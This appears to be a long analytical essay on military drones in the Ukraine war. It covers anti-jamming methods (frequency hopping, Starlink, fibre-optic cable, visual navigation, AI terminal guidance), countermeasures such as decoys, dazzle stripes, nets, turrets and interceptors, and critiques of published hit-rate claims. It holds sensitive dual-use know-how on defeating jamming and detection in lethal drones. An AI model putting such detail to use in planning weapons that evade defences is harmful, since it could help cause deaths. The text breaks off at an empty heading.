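Frequency hopping does not shorten a drone's range, but it needs better radios at both ends. CSIS's main examples are reconnaissance aircraft, which usually come back. The American company Skydio sent Ukraine an early model that used fixed frequencies, and it performed badly under Russian jamming. Another American company, Shield AI, combined hopping with stronger links and software for navigating without satellites. Its V-BAT aircraft passed a test against seven powerful jammers in 2024. It then took off about 40 kilometres behind the front, flew another 95 kilometres into contested territory and found a Russian anti-aircraft missile battery, which Ukrainian forces struck with rockets. Ukraine ordered more than 200 Shield AI drones, but it builds millions of FPV drones.

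Starlink sends the pilot's commands and the drone's video through satellites. The terminal's antenna points at the sky, so it picks up less noise from a jammer on the ground. The pilot's distance from the drone and any hills between them no longer matter. Oleksiy Babenko, the director of a drone company, put the price of a terminal at about 18,000 hryvnias ($420) in Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones*. Adding one would nearly double the price of a Lupynis-10 drone.

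The Hornet can also lose its Starlink signal during sharp manoeuvres or steep dives, according to Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment and a former drone operator. He told Business Insider this in August 2026, and the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal summarised his remarks. A dive probably tilts the antenna away from the satellites. If the signal drops, the drone's target lock finishes the attack without it.

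Visual navigation replaces satellite navigation. Software works out the drone's position by matching roads, rivers and other landmarks below it with satellite images stored on board. It can also estimate how far the drone has moved by measuring how the ground shifts between camera frames, but errors in this estimate accumulate. An error of two percent would put a drone two kilometres off course after 100 kilometres, unless a match with a stored image corrected it.

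Neither method uses radio, so jamming and false satellite signals don't affect them, but both need ground with enough distinctive features. CSIS reports that Skydio's visual navigation at first worked only below 30 metres, because the cameras could not pick out enough detail from higher up. The company later raised the limit to 300 metres. Fog or fresh snow could hide landmarks from any such system. Visual navigation also doesn't transmit video or commands, so a drone may reach the right place while its pilot still can't show it a target.

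Fibre-optic cable is the only one of these methods that protects the pilot's control from launch to impact. The drone unwinds a thin glass fibre from a spool as it flies, and the picture and commands travel through it as light. The U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones* rates the risk of disruption as negligible and the risk of interception as virtually nonexistent. The drone is also harder to detect because it sends no radio signals. The cable follows the drone behind a hill or a row of trees, as The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s Fiber-Optic Drone War* notes, so the pilot keeps a picture where radio fails. Until the last moment, he can choose a weak spot on a tank or turn the drone away.

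The spool alone weighs more than a kilogram, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). That is a heavy load for small drones like Jajcay's, which carried charges of up to 1.5 kilograms. Most Ukrainian units fly fibre drones 15 to 25 kilometres, though RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) mentions cables of up to 50 kilometres. Soldiers complained to Ukrainska Pravda of bad spools and whole deliveries of defective drones. A single kink or overtightened turn during winding can ruin a spool of bare fibre.

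The cable can also break in flight, and the crew then loses the drone. DroneXL (2026) reported in March on a drone that carries both fibre and radio, so the pilot can switch to radio if the cable snaps. An engineer in the platoon of Tetyana Chornovol, a member of parliament who commands drone crews, built it. The radio link adds about $60 to the price, but once the pilot switches to it, the drone is vulnerable to jamming for the rest of the flight.

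### The turn to fibre, 2024 to 2025

Russia began using fibre-optic drones on a large scale in 2024, and Ukraine was slow to respond. Machine vision, the image-processing software behind terminal guidance, was not ready. The company head who complained about front-line jamming also blamed weak guidance algorithms for the slow progress. The Institute for the Study of War reports that in May 2025 a developer who had tested machine-vision drones for almost two years still called the technology "raw".

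Fibre-optic drones did not need new algorithms. Armies had used wire-guided missiles for decades, and an FPV pilot could fly a fibre drone with the skills he already had. The institute thinks Russian developers worked on fibre alongside machine vision so they would not have to wait for machine vision to mature. From mid-2024 these drones let Russia make precise attacks on armoured vehicles despite jamming. They were also simple enough to mass-produce, and Ukraine then had to catch up.

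Fibre used to cost about as much as a guidance module and worked more reliably. Militarnyi gives an earlier price of about $4 to $5 a kilometre, or $80 to $100 for 20 kilometres. In early 2026, according to Militarnyi, Chinese suppliers raised their prices to $20 and sometimes $30 a kilometre, which brought the price of 20 kilometres to at least $400. 404 Media reports a smaller rise, from $2.33 a kilometre in 2025 to $5.83 in 2026, but even at that price 20 kilometres costs $117, more than a TFL-1 module. Babenko calculated that 35 kilometres would cost $700, well above the price of a Starlink terminal.

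Guidance software was spreading at the same time. By November 2025 Ukraine had dozens of systems, some of them in thousands of drones, though people in the industry told Reuters that the software often still needed improvement. The following month Kohanets reported in *New AI-Guided Drone System Helps Ukraine Bypass Russian Jamming* that the Lviv company DoD Solution had equipped military drones with guidance that could follow moving targets. By then the drone maker Vyriy had begun mass production of an FPV model with the TFL-1 module. LB.ua's *Ukrainian Defence Forces use more than 70 AI and computer vision systems* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the defence ministry counted more than 70 such systems in use and over 200 companies making drones with AI. Those figures count products and companies, so they don't measure the share of drones with terminal guidance. The ministry wants such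 technology in every drone at the front.

Ukraine kept buying fibre-optic drones. Its military received 374,000 of them in 2025 through the Defence Procurement Agency. By April 2026 it had received more than 92 percent of that number again, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). That is about 344,000 drones in under four months, nearly three times the monthly rate of the year before. The defence ministry had to let manufacturers raise their contract prices to keep deliveries going. Its willingness to pay suggests that terminal guidance had become a useful alternative for some attacks, while pilots who need a clear picture all the way to the target still have good reason to want a cable.

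### Mid-range drones under jamming

A mid-range strike drone can fly much further than most cables reach, so it needs other protection. Konyk (2026), in *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics*, summarises the ministry's account of how these drones navigate. Russian electronic warfare can jam or falsify satellite navigation more than 50 kilometres behind the front, so the drone relies on visual navigation to stay on course. Before launch, planning software chooses a route that uses the terrain and gaps in Russian radar coverage. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* adds that the planners take account of known jammers.

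An operator flies the drone at first, and the onboard system takes over as it nears a designated area. RBC-Ukraine's *AI drones behind severing of key Crimea supply routes, says Defense Ministry* (2026) explains that this timing matters because jamming is often strongest near fixed targets. The software then searches the video for particular types of equipment. If the target is an air defence position, the software identifies a launcher or radar, locks on by itself and steers the drone into a dive.

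If the drones work as the ministry describes, they close the main gap in an FPV drone's protection against jamming. Software that can lock onto a target itself does not need the pilot's links at that moment, and visual navigation can bring the drone to the area without satellites. The ministry does not say how often this succeeds, and much of the fourfold rise in mid-range strikes could be due to more drones being launched.

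This protection also reduces human control. In August the ministry said that drones strike on an operator's command and that a person makes the final decision. Jamming can block that command if it has to reach the drone after the drone has found a target. An operator can avoid this by giving the command before launch, but he has not yet seen the particular vehicle that the drone will hit.

The head of testing at The Fourth Law told NPR that AI drones are hard to jam, which is more accurate than calling them "immune". Once a drone with terminal guidance has locked onto a target, it can reach the target without a radio signal, so jamming alone cannot stop the attack. An FPV drone that needs its pilot's radio link to lock on can still be jammed before then.

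## Decoys, nets, guns and interceptors

A drone that has locked onto its target no longer needs its radio, so defenders can't rely on radio jamming, which affects even drones nobody has noticed. They have to detect each drone and then either deceive its camera or destroy it. The drone is still a small aircraft of plastic, plywood or foam that has to fly the rest of the way, but shooting it down may be hard, depending mostly on how late the defenders notice it and what weapons they have.

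### The Molniya over Zaporizhzhia

The clearest public test involves a Russian drone, but the same physics applies to Ukrainian ones. The Molniya is a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, built largely of plywood, with a declared range of up to 40 kilometres. The ordinary version needs an operator and a radio link. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* describes a version that needs neither. Its camera and onboard computer handle navigation, the search for a target and the final attack. On 3 July 2026 the broadcaster 24 Kanal reported a warning from the radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov that Russian forces were using this version on a large scale around Zaporizhzhia and that drone detectors did not work on it.

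Ukrainian crews had already shot down some AI-equipped Molniyas. sUAS News' *Ukraine's Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped "Molniya" Drones for the First Time* (2026) dates the first interceptions to late June, although they were not reported until July. Police, National Guard and anti-aircraft units took part, using two models of interceptor drone from the Ukrainian company General Cherry. Both models were already in use against Molniyas, and in March they had accounted for 43 percent of all those Ukraine brought down.

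The interceptions show that the headline's "can't be detected" is too strong, because a crew has to find a drone before sending an interceptor after it. But a few interceptions don't establish a success rate, and no published data show how many autonomous Molniyas got through. One hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July and killed three people. An interceptor also needs time to take off and catch up, so these interceptions are better evidence about drones on their way to a target than about an FPV drone in its last 500 metres.

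### Detecting a drone that transmits nothing

Many drone detectors are radio receivers. They pick up the video that a drone sends to its pilot, or other signals on its control link, and warn the soldier carrying them. They can't detect a drone that transmits nothing.

Terminal guidance alone does not make a drone radio-silent, because a pilot who chooses the target still needs video. A drone becomes radio-silent when the operator's link is removed, as on the autonomous Molniya, or replaced with a cable.

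Other sensors don't depend on the drone's transmissions. A radar sends out a pulse and detects the echo. Both the pulse and the echo spread out as they travel, so the echo's strength falls with the fourth power of distance. A drone that reflects a ten-thousandth as much as a large aircraft is therefore detectable at only a tenth of the distance. Low flight shortens the range further, because hills, trees and buildings block the signal. According to Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026), even a radar on a mast or hilltop can spot a drone only a few kilometres out, and radar is almost useless against small FPV drones. At the front, a working radar also reveals its position.

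Defenders are left to detect these drones by sight and sound. Early in the war, Ukrainian troops listened for long-range Russian drones with networked mobile phones strapped to poles and trees. Experienced soldiers can recognise an FPV drone by its sound. But the Hornet approaches very quietly, according to *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026), which draws largely on Russian examinations of wreckage. Beskrestnov says the autonomous Molniya has a weak radar echo and gives off little heat, so defenders may not detect it until it is very close.

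A Russian artillery commander with the call sign Porog gave a more confident account of the Hornet in June. "No, it is not invisible," he said in remarks carried by the Russian state outlet Vesti, adding that radars detect it well and that jamming works if the jammer is switched on in advance. He gave no numbers and had reason to sound reassuring. His condition about jamming is plausible, because a jammer switched on after the target lock is too late. On 1 December 2026, Lenta.ru reported a manufacturer's claim that its new jamming system, Anti-Hornet, had reached the front.

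### How much time the defender has

Shumlianskyi reports that the Hornet usually locks on from 300 to 500 metres and can reach 200 kilometres an hour in its dive. At that speed, it covers the distance in about five to nine seconds. The table shows the time between detection and impact for a straight approach at constant speed.

| Distance at detection | FPV drone at 80 km/h | Hornet cruising at 110 km/h | Hornet diving at 200 km/h |
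|---|---|---|---|
| 3 km | 135 s | 98 s | not applicable |
| 500 m | 22.5 s | 16 s | 9 s |
| 300 m | 13.5 s | 10 s | 5 s |
| 100 m | 4.5 s | 3 s | 2 s |

In that time a guard has to notice the drone, decide that it is hostile, turn his weapon and hit a small target. A driver in a noisy cab may never hear it. But a team whose radar picks up a Hornet three kilometres away has more than a minute and a half. Time is short because the drone is fast and is detected late, and a piloted drone would give the defender no more of it.

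Automatic steering may help the defender slightly. A drone in its final dive is heading for one known object, so a gunner beside that object knows where it will end up. Shumlianskyi also mentions reports of Hornets that missed because the automatic system had stricter limits on manoeuvring or failed to account for small obstacles.

### Dummies, stripes and rain

A decoy has to work before the drone locks on to a target, when it might fool the pilot, the recognition software or both. Once the computer is following a real truck, a dummy truck 50 metres away makes no difference unless the tracker drifts off the real one. From 500 metres, a dummy doesn't need much detail, because the example camera shows a truck as a smudge five pixels wide. A reconnaissance drone with a better camera and time to circle is harder to fool.

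Russia has been deploying more decoys. *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026) reports that China is supplying it with growing numbers of inflatable models of military equipment. In December, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* described dummy weapons left in plain view near real ones that were much better concealed. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) reports on uniformed mannequins along roads in occupied territory, posed as the small crews that shoot at drones. Analysts at the Telegram channel Exilenova+, which published the footage, thought the mannequins were probably meant to fool drones that detect and engage targets by themselves. That would make sense if the Hornet's target list includes such crews, as Shumlianskyi suspects because the drone has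 in some cases switched to attacking infantry.

It is unknown how well decoys work against targeting software. Édouard Maurin, who served in a command post at Pokrovsk and founded a company that makes decoys, proposes aiming deception at the whole automated chain of sensing and classification. But in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He also expects software trained on confirmed fakes to learn to label them. In October 2026, LB.ua interviewed Maksym Savanevskyi, communications director of the Ukrainian developer The Fourth Law, about AI guidance, including what dummy targets achieve and whether deceiving the software is realistic.

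Paint is a cheaper form of deception. By June 2026 Russian trucks were appearing with black and white stripes, like the dazzle camouflage of First World War ships. Chapple reports in *Zebra Trucks* that the patterns can potentially hide vehicles from Ukrainian drones, but that experts expect any vivid pattern to work only briefly. Todd Humphreys explains why in Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026). The drone's neural network may fail to classify a striped truck because the truck doesn't resemble the pictures used in training, but engineers can fix this by retraining the network on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles.

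Stripes interfere only with recognition. A person can still see a zebra-striped truck and put a cursor on it, and strong contrast should make the truck easier to track for software that follows a patch of pixels. In *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front*, a Hornet operator with the call sign Malina told the Ukrainian outlet NV that his crew welcomed the painting and that the Russians should keep doing it. He declined to elaborate, and he would be unlikely to admit it if the stripes worked.

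Bad weather can affect the camera without any action by the defender. In the trial where light rain sent a D4 off course for about 20 minutes, the operators let the drone correct itself, according to The Kyiv Independent. In combat, such a detour would use up battery and give the other side more chances to detect the drone. Darkness offers some concealment from the Hornet, which normally carries daytime cameras, but Shumlianskyi cites attacks at dusk and Russian reports of experiments with a thermal camera. Poor visibility can also hamper the defender's weapons. Russia's Yolka interceptor, which also steers by camera, reportedly performs worse when launched towards the sun.

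### Nets, guns and interceptor drones

A net works against any drone, however it is steered. The mesh can tangle the propellers or set off the charge before the drone reaches the vehicle. The drone's camera may not reveal the net in time. With the example camera, a cord three millimetres thick doesn't fill a single pixel until it is about 1.2 metres away, and a drone flying at 80 kilometres an hour covers that distance in roughly a twentieth of a second. Software that tracks only the vehicle would steer the drone straight into the mesh.

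Drones of both armies have flown through holes and open ends in nets to hit vehicles underneath, according to RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026). The nets along supply roads are ineffective against the Hornet, according to Russian assessments cited by Shumlianskyi. Its weight and speed may be part of the reason. A 15-kilogram Hornet diving at 200 kilometres an hour carries about 30 times the energy of a three-kilogram FPV drone flying at 80, so a net that stops the FPV drone may not stop the Hornet.

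The same Russian assessments rate small arms poorly, because a bullet can pass through the Hornet without hitting anything vital. Gunners also struggle to aim in the time available, and Meduza considers this problem unsolved even for the newer gun mounts. Two remedies under development or in use are firing many cheap rounds very quickly and firing costlier shells that burst near the drone, so they don't have to hit it directly.

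Automatic turrets address the aiming problem. NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) reports that at least 12 heavy machine-gun turrets were in place around Kyiv by early October, with eight more planned for the region. Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, an Air Force reserve officer, explained that radar tracks the incoming drone while an optical system computes where it will be, so the turret can fire ahead of it. He added that attack drones fly low near the target, where the turrets stand, and may slow down there to aim accurately. Ukraine's Air Force said the turrets were already shooting down jet-powered drones, which are faster than a Hornet. A truck on a country road is unlikely to have the turret protection that a city can give a power station.

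Interceptor drones reach further than guns. Russian sources in Shumlianskyi's account call them the best answer to the Hornet. The interceptors can be FPV drones or the Yolka, which has no warhead and destroys its target by ramming it. Russia has also presented two new counter-drone systems, one of which is related to the Molniya and roughly half its size. Euromaidan Press' *Russia unveils two counter-drone systems to stop Ukrainian UAVs* notes that the announcement does not give how many launches are needed per target or how many of the systems Russia will build.

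### Guarding a supply road

As Ukrainian attacks on trucks and fuel tankers increased in the spring of 2026, Russian forces added mobile fire teams and short-range missiles along their supply roads behind the front. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov promised an integrated air defence system covering the whole of Russia by November.

Roads are hard to defend because they are long. If a fire team can protect one kilometre of road in each direction, a 100-kilometre road needs 50 teams. With four soldiers per team and three shifts a day, that means 600 people. The attacker can still send several drones at once to any point along the road, and Ukrainian drone crews were already striking fire teams in May. RSIS judges that constant surveillance with fire teams, or nets along the full length of such routes, would be extremely costly and slow to put in place. Nets also don't protect trucks from mines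 already on the road, which some Ukrainian drones drop instead of diving at vehicles. These mines led to traffic restrictions on part of the R-280 highway in May.

Russian claims of high interception rates are difficult to check. The deputy commander for unmanned systems in Malina's detachment told NV that both sides inflate their successes. His crew also says it found and destroyed a counter-drone system soon after Russian state television presented the system as unrivalled. This is a single case, but it shows that counter-drone systems also need protection.

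### What replaces a cheap jammer

A jammer can disrupt ten vulnerable drones as easily as one. It uses electricity instead of ammunition, and its operator doesn't have to aim it. Physical defences lack most of these advantages. Crews have to detect and intercept each drone separately, and a large attack can exhaust them or their ammunition.

Maurin puts the Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor built as a cheap alternative to missiles, at $2,500. That is about five times the price of a complete Lupynis-10, but closer to that of a Hornet, which a German analyst estimates at under €5,000. If half of the interceptors hit, the defender spends an average of $5,000 on each drone he brings down. A Western anti-aircraft missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million, so using one against either drone makes sense only to protect something very valuable.

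The price of the drone is only part of the calculation, since an interceptor that saves a loaded fuel tanker may be worth several times its cost. But the defender also pays for sensors and trained crews on days when no drones come. Ukraine's 23rd National Guard Brigade, one of the units involved in the Molniya interceptions, reported hitting 10,000 Russian drones in the Zaporizhzhia region between January and early November 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine. The figure is the brigade's own count and includes drones of every kind. It averages about 33 a day, so physical interception is feasible on a large scale for an army that can supply the people and the interceptors.

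Meduza argues that jamming is still worthwhile because getting around it makes drones much more expensive. This is true of fibre-optic cable at 2026 prices, but less so of terminal guidance, which adds little to the price of an FPV drone. Interceptors can impose a larger cost. Russia has begun attacking Kyiv with jet-powered versions of its long-range drones, which most interceptors are too slow to catch. The jet engine costs roughly ten times as much as the piston engine it replaces.

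## Hit rates and battlefield results

Published hit rates for Ukrainian attack drones range from 10 to 100 percent, partly because people count attempts differently. An army deciding how many drones to buy should count every drone it unpacks. A company selling guidance software has reason to count only flights in which the pilot locked onto a target, because the software can't prevent most earlier failures.

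If 100 drones take off, 60 lock onto a target, and 48 hit, the hit rate is 48 percent per launch and 80 percent per lock.

### Six hit rates from one team

Jajcay's team flew ordinary piloted drones with no terminal guidance, and the hit rate in his records varies widely depending on how one counts. He reports that about a quarter of all drones had a technical fault that prevented takeoff. So of 100 drones prepared for launch, about 75 would fly and about 32 would hit and explode.

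| What counts as an attempt | What counts as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every mission that command requested | Charge explodes on the target | 20 to 30% |
| Every drone prepared for launch | Charge explodes on the target | about 32% |
| Every drone launched | Charge explodes on the target | 43% |
| Every drone launched | Drone reaches the target, even if the charge fails | about 53% |
| Every launched drone that Russian jamming did not bring down | Charge explodes on the target | about 62% |
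| Every launched drone that no jamming or interference brought down | Drone reaches the target, even if the charge fails | about 84% |

The lower rows are based on the assumption that Jajcay's categories of failure don't overlap. The last figure, for drones with no AI on board, is higher than most of the rates that companies advertise for AI drones.

Hits also vary in their effect. The Bumblebee at Borysivka hit the building its pilot had chosen, but nobody knows whether it hurt anyone inside. A drone that hits a tank's thick front armour may achieve very little.

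### The published figures

| Claim | Who made it | Sample | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10–20% to 70–80% | People interviewed by CSIS | Not stated | March 2025 |
| Two to four times as effective | The Fourth Law's chief executive, in DroneXL | Not stated | September 2025 |
| From 20% to 80% | The same executive, in The Kyiv Independent | One brigade, flights not stated | October 2025 |
| Every launch hit | Test data for TFL-1, in RBC-Ukraine | 10 launches | November 2025 |
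| A strike 20 km away | The pilot Mex, in Pavlov and Hunder | One strike | November 2025 |
| Over 70% direct hits | Bumblebee sales pamphlet, in DroneXL | Not stated | January 2026 |

The broadest claim comes from Kateryna Bondar's CSIS report. Breaking Defense (2025) led its coverage with her finding that AI had improved the odds of a hit "three- or four-fold". Bondar drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. She writes that several interviewees from different organisations agreed the figures were correct, but their agreement doesn't show that anyone measured the hit rates.

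The multiplier also depends on the pilots' hit rate without terminal guidance. A rise from 20 percent to 70 or 80 percent is roughly fourfold, but a rise from 10 to 70 percent is sevenfold. The CSIS report separately gives highly skilled operators a success rate of 30 to 50 percent. If terminal guidance raised their rate to 70 to 80 percent, they would hit only 1.4 to 2.7 times as often.

Before these results, Max Makarchuk, a Ukrainian official, forecast that AI could raise hit rates from between 30 and 50 percent to 80 percent, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine aims to produce game-changing drones*.

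The Fourth Law has changed its estimate of how much TFL-1 improves mission success. Defence Connect's *The Fourth Law announces successful results* carries an earlier company claim that the module made missions two to five times as successful. By September 2025 the range was two to four times, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025), which relied on a company press release. In October, Azhnyuk gave a preliminary result of a rise from 20 to 80 percent, a fourfold increase that matches the top of the September range. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) repeated the brigade's figure that month alongside the older multiplier of up to five. RazomUA used "4 times more accurately" in a headline, though the article gives the range as two to four.

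An improvement in hit rate of "up to four times" can't apply to every unit, because a fourfold gain is possible only for a unit that starts at 25 percent or below. A team that already hits with 43 percent of its launches could improve by a factor of 2.3 at most, and only if every launch hit.

In Jajcay's records, about ten percent of sorties fail because the drone is a dud, and another six percent or so fail because of Ukrainian jamming and interference from other drones. Terminal guidance cannot prevent duds and does little against the interference. If the brigade had similar problems, an 80 percent hit rate would mean that only about four percent of its launches failed for any other reason, including Russian jamming before the lock, dead batteries and trees. I doubt that, even for one brigade. More likely, the brigade had much more reliable drones than Jajcay's, counted duds as hits, or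 left out flights that never reached a lock.

The ten launches are the only result with a stated sample size. RBC-Ukraine took this result from the French newspaper Le Monde, which also quoted a soldier who saw the module track a moving target from 400 metres. If the true hit rate under the test conditions were 74 percent, ten hits in a row would happen about one time in 20. At Jajcay's 43 percent, it would happen about twice in 10,000 attempts. The module therefore almost certainly did better in those tests than Jajcay's drones did in combat, but targets are much easier to hit on a test range. According to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*, army units immediately asked for 30 more modules.

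Bumblebee's hit rate of over 70 percent comes from a sales pamphlet that C. J. Chivers of The New York Times obtained. He also cites a manufacturer's pamphlet that counted more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025. That would be a large sample if the hit rate covered all of them, but neither account of the pamphlet links the two numbers. A rate that high could still be consistent with the National Guard technicians' view that skilled pilots are more accurate. A good pilot with a clear video feed may place a drone more precisely than the software does, but hit less often over a month when jamming repeatedly cuts his link.

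Mex, an experienced pilot in Ukraine's 58th brigade, judged that he could not have made his strike by hand. The brigade's commander has said that its pilots have used TFL-1 since March 2025, though Pavlov and Hunder don't name the system Mex used. Mex's judgement deserves some weight as evidence that the technology can make an otherwise impossible attack succeed. But one success doesn't establish a hit rate, and Mex may have tried several times before it.

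### What a fair comparison would hold constant

A before-and-after figure from one brigade combines the effect of the module with the effects of everything else that changed. Jajcay notes that in winter Ukraine is dark for 14 hours a day, and that few of his drones had night vision. A brigade that measured its old drones in January and its new ones in July would probably see an improvement even if the module did nothing.

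A fair comparison of hit rates with and without terminal guidance also requires crews of similar skill. It can take months to train a highly proficient FPV pilot, while CSIS reports that learning the automatic functions usually takes less than a day. Terminal guidance should therefore help novices most, and a result from new pilots would exaggerate the benefit to veterans. The targets have to be comparable, because a parked truck in a field is easier to hit than a moving one among trees. The jamming has to be similar too, since the module adds little where the pilot's link holds all the way to the target.

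A raw comparison can also make the module look worse than it is if a unit saves its few guided drones for targets that ordinary ones can't reach, as with Mex's tank.

The cleanest solution is to choose at random which drone a crew flies on each mission and have someone outside the company record every launch. About 20 flights with each kind of drone would be enough to detect a real rise in the hit rate from 20 to 80 percent. Reliably detecting a rise from 43 to 62 percent, the gain that complete immunity to Russian jamming would have given Jajcay's team, would take about 110 flights with each. At $500 a drone, the larger trial would use about $110,000 worth of drones, most of which the unit would have flown anyway. No published result for these systems comes from such a trial.

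### The cost of a hit

Jajcay puts the materials for one FPV sortie at about $500. At a hit rate of 20 percent, a hit takes five sorties on average and costs $2,500. A $70 module raises the cost of a sortie to $570, so at a hit rate of 80 percent, a hit costs about $713.

| Hit rate without and with the module | Cost per hit without | Cost per hit with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | $2,500 | $713 | down 71% |
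| 20% and 40% | $2,500 | $1,425 | down 43% |
| 43% and 62% | $1,163 | $919 | down 21% |
| 43% and 43% | $1,163 | $1,326 | up 14% |

The module pays for itself if it raises the hit rate by more than 14 percent of its starting value, for example from 43 to 49 percent. This threshold matters more than the dispute over the 80 percent figure, because an army that rejects every company's figures still has good reason to buy the module if it expects a gain of six percentage points.

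Current prices are a little lower than in the example. Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones* gives the manufacturer's price for a Vyriy-10 with the module as 18,500 hryvnias, or about $448 when it went on sale in September 2025. The Lupynis-10 costs about $480 with the module and $410 without it, so the rise in hit rate from 20 to 80 percent would cut the cost per hit from $2,050 to $600. Jajcay's $500 may be closer to the full cost of a sortie, because a drone's list price doesn't necessarily include the explosive charge. The thermal-camera Lupynis costs about $1,120, so a hit at night would cost $1,400 even at an 80 percent hit rate.

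CSIS also expresses the saving as one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These counts add no new evidence because they follow from the same interviewees' hit rates. A unit needs an average of eight or nine drones per hit at a 12 percent hit rate and 1.3 at 75 percent.

Jajcay's economic objection goes beyond the hit rate. Most of his team's sorties were against targets that a mortar or a bomb-dropping drone had already struck, and a mortar shell costs less than $100. In his experience, fewer than 10% of missions achieved something only an FPV drone could do. Better guidance doesn't make the redundant missions worthwhile. However, he could not remember a target beyond mortar range, and the largest Ukrainian drone campaign of 2026 targeted vehicles far beyond it.

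### The campaign against Russian supply routes

Ukraine began to increase its mid-range strikes in late December 2025, with a marked increase from March, according to an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) that CEPA cites. korabelov.info's *Ukraine has gained the upper hand in the drone war* (2026) cites an early ISW count of more than 350 strikes, including 143 on logistics facilities and 52 on command posts. On 27 May, Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov announced a "logistics lockdown" to expand the campaign (Gwara Media, 2026).

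That week BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking unit, confirmed footage of at least 14 attacks on vehicles carrying food, fuel and ammunition. At least ten took place between the Russian border and the occupied city of Mariupol. Clément Molin, an analyst at the think tank Atum Mundi, told BBC News he had confirmed that 150 vehicles were destroyed more than 20 kilometres behind the front. He thought this was about half of the total.

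These are minimum figures, because analysts can confirm only what somebody has filmed and published. They also contain no misses, since Ukrainian units have little reason to publish video of failed Hornet attacks.

Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute told the BBC that some brigades may need up to 1,000 tonnes of supplies a day. At ten tonnes per truck, 300 trucks could carry three days' supplies for one such brigade. Russia has many brigades in Ukraine, so the direct loss of 300 vehicles would be bearable. The larger effect probably came from what drivers and commanders did to avoid further losses. Russia shortened its convoys, a Ukrainian drone brigade reported vehicles driving across fields and on dirt roads, and the Russian-appointed head of occupied Kherson restricted civilian traffic.

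By the end of May the strikes were disrupting Russian logistics from Luhansk to Crimea, according to ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, May 31, 2026* (2026). In September, Militarnyi's *Operation Vivaldi* (2026) described a two-stage operation that first isolated an area up to 50 kilometres deep and pushed Russian supplies onto longer routes.

A defence source told Janes on 2 September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, or about 110 a day, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) describes the targets as inside Russia, while the road attacks that the BBC confirmed were in occupied Ukraine. Molin's count also dates from before most of those three months. Dividing the vehicles he counted by the number of Hornets would therefore give a meaningless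 hit rate.

TechRadar's *Ex-Google CEO is key to Ukraine's most formidable drone weapon to date* puts the price of a Hornet at $5,000, so 10,000 of them would cost $50 million. If one in ten destroyed a vehicle, Ukraine would spend $50,000 per vehicle, roughly what an ordinary truck is worth without its cargo. If half did, it would spend $10,000 per vehicle, far less than the truck is worth.

### How much of this was AI?

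The number of successful strikes is the number of launches multiplied by the hit rate, which cannot exceed 100 percent. The deputy commander for unmanned systems in the Omega detachment, whose call sign is Chicago, told NV that his unit now achieves as many successful strikes in a day as it used to in a week. That sevenfold increase would have required 75 percent more launches if the hit rate rose from 20 to 80 percent, and nearly five times as many if it rose from 40 to 60 percent.

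The number of launches certainly grew. Comparable Ukrainian drones cost more and reached the front in single-digit quantities, and each launch took days of planning. With the Hornet, the Omega crew sometimes started at five in the morning and launched one drone after another until the operators were exhausted. Chicago lists the built-in AI first among the reasons for the improvement, then price and mass production, but he also credits better tactics, crew experience, closer work with intelligence units and quicker decisions. In *Meet the Drones Attacking Russia*, Korshak (2026) also acknowledges the newer, better drones but says that success ultimately depends on the pilots.

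The best evidence about satellite links comes from Russia's attacks on Ukrainian supply lines. Russia intensified these attacks in January 2026, chiefly after its developers began fitting Starlink terminals to drones at scale, according to ISW (2026). SpaceX, which runs Starlink, blocked Russian users in Ukraine on 1 February, and Russia's ability to hit supply routes at longer ranges then began to decline. This is close to a natural experiment, because Russia lost the link but kept its drones and crews. It suggests that a reliable long-distance link accounts for much of such a campaign's effectiveness. No comparable test has isolated the effect of the Hornet's AI.

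Other changes also helped. In March, Russian military bloggers complained that Ukrainian FPV drones were using new frequencies to avoid jamming and reach further, according to NV's *Ukraine's drone swarms systematically dismantle Russian frontline logistics* (2026). Euromaidan Press' *ISW* (2026) reports that Ukrainian strikes were also wearing down Russian air defences, which made it easier for later drones to get through. It adds that units had shifted their attacks from infantry towards artillery, supplies and drone operators. This shift accounts for some of the increase in destroyed trucks.

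The AI probably helps most at the end of the flight, when the satellite link may fail in a dive and the target is moving. It also lets a crew launch again sooner, because the operator doesn't have to steer each drone until impact. Range and satellite links let Ukraine reach the roads, and cheap mass production seems the most likely main cause of the growth in strikes. No published data separate these effects well enough to put a percentage on the AI's contribution.

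### The sceptics and the evidence since 2025

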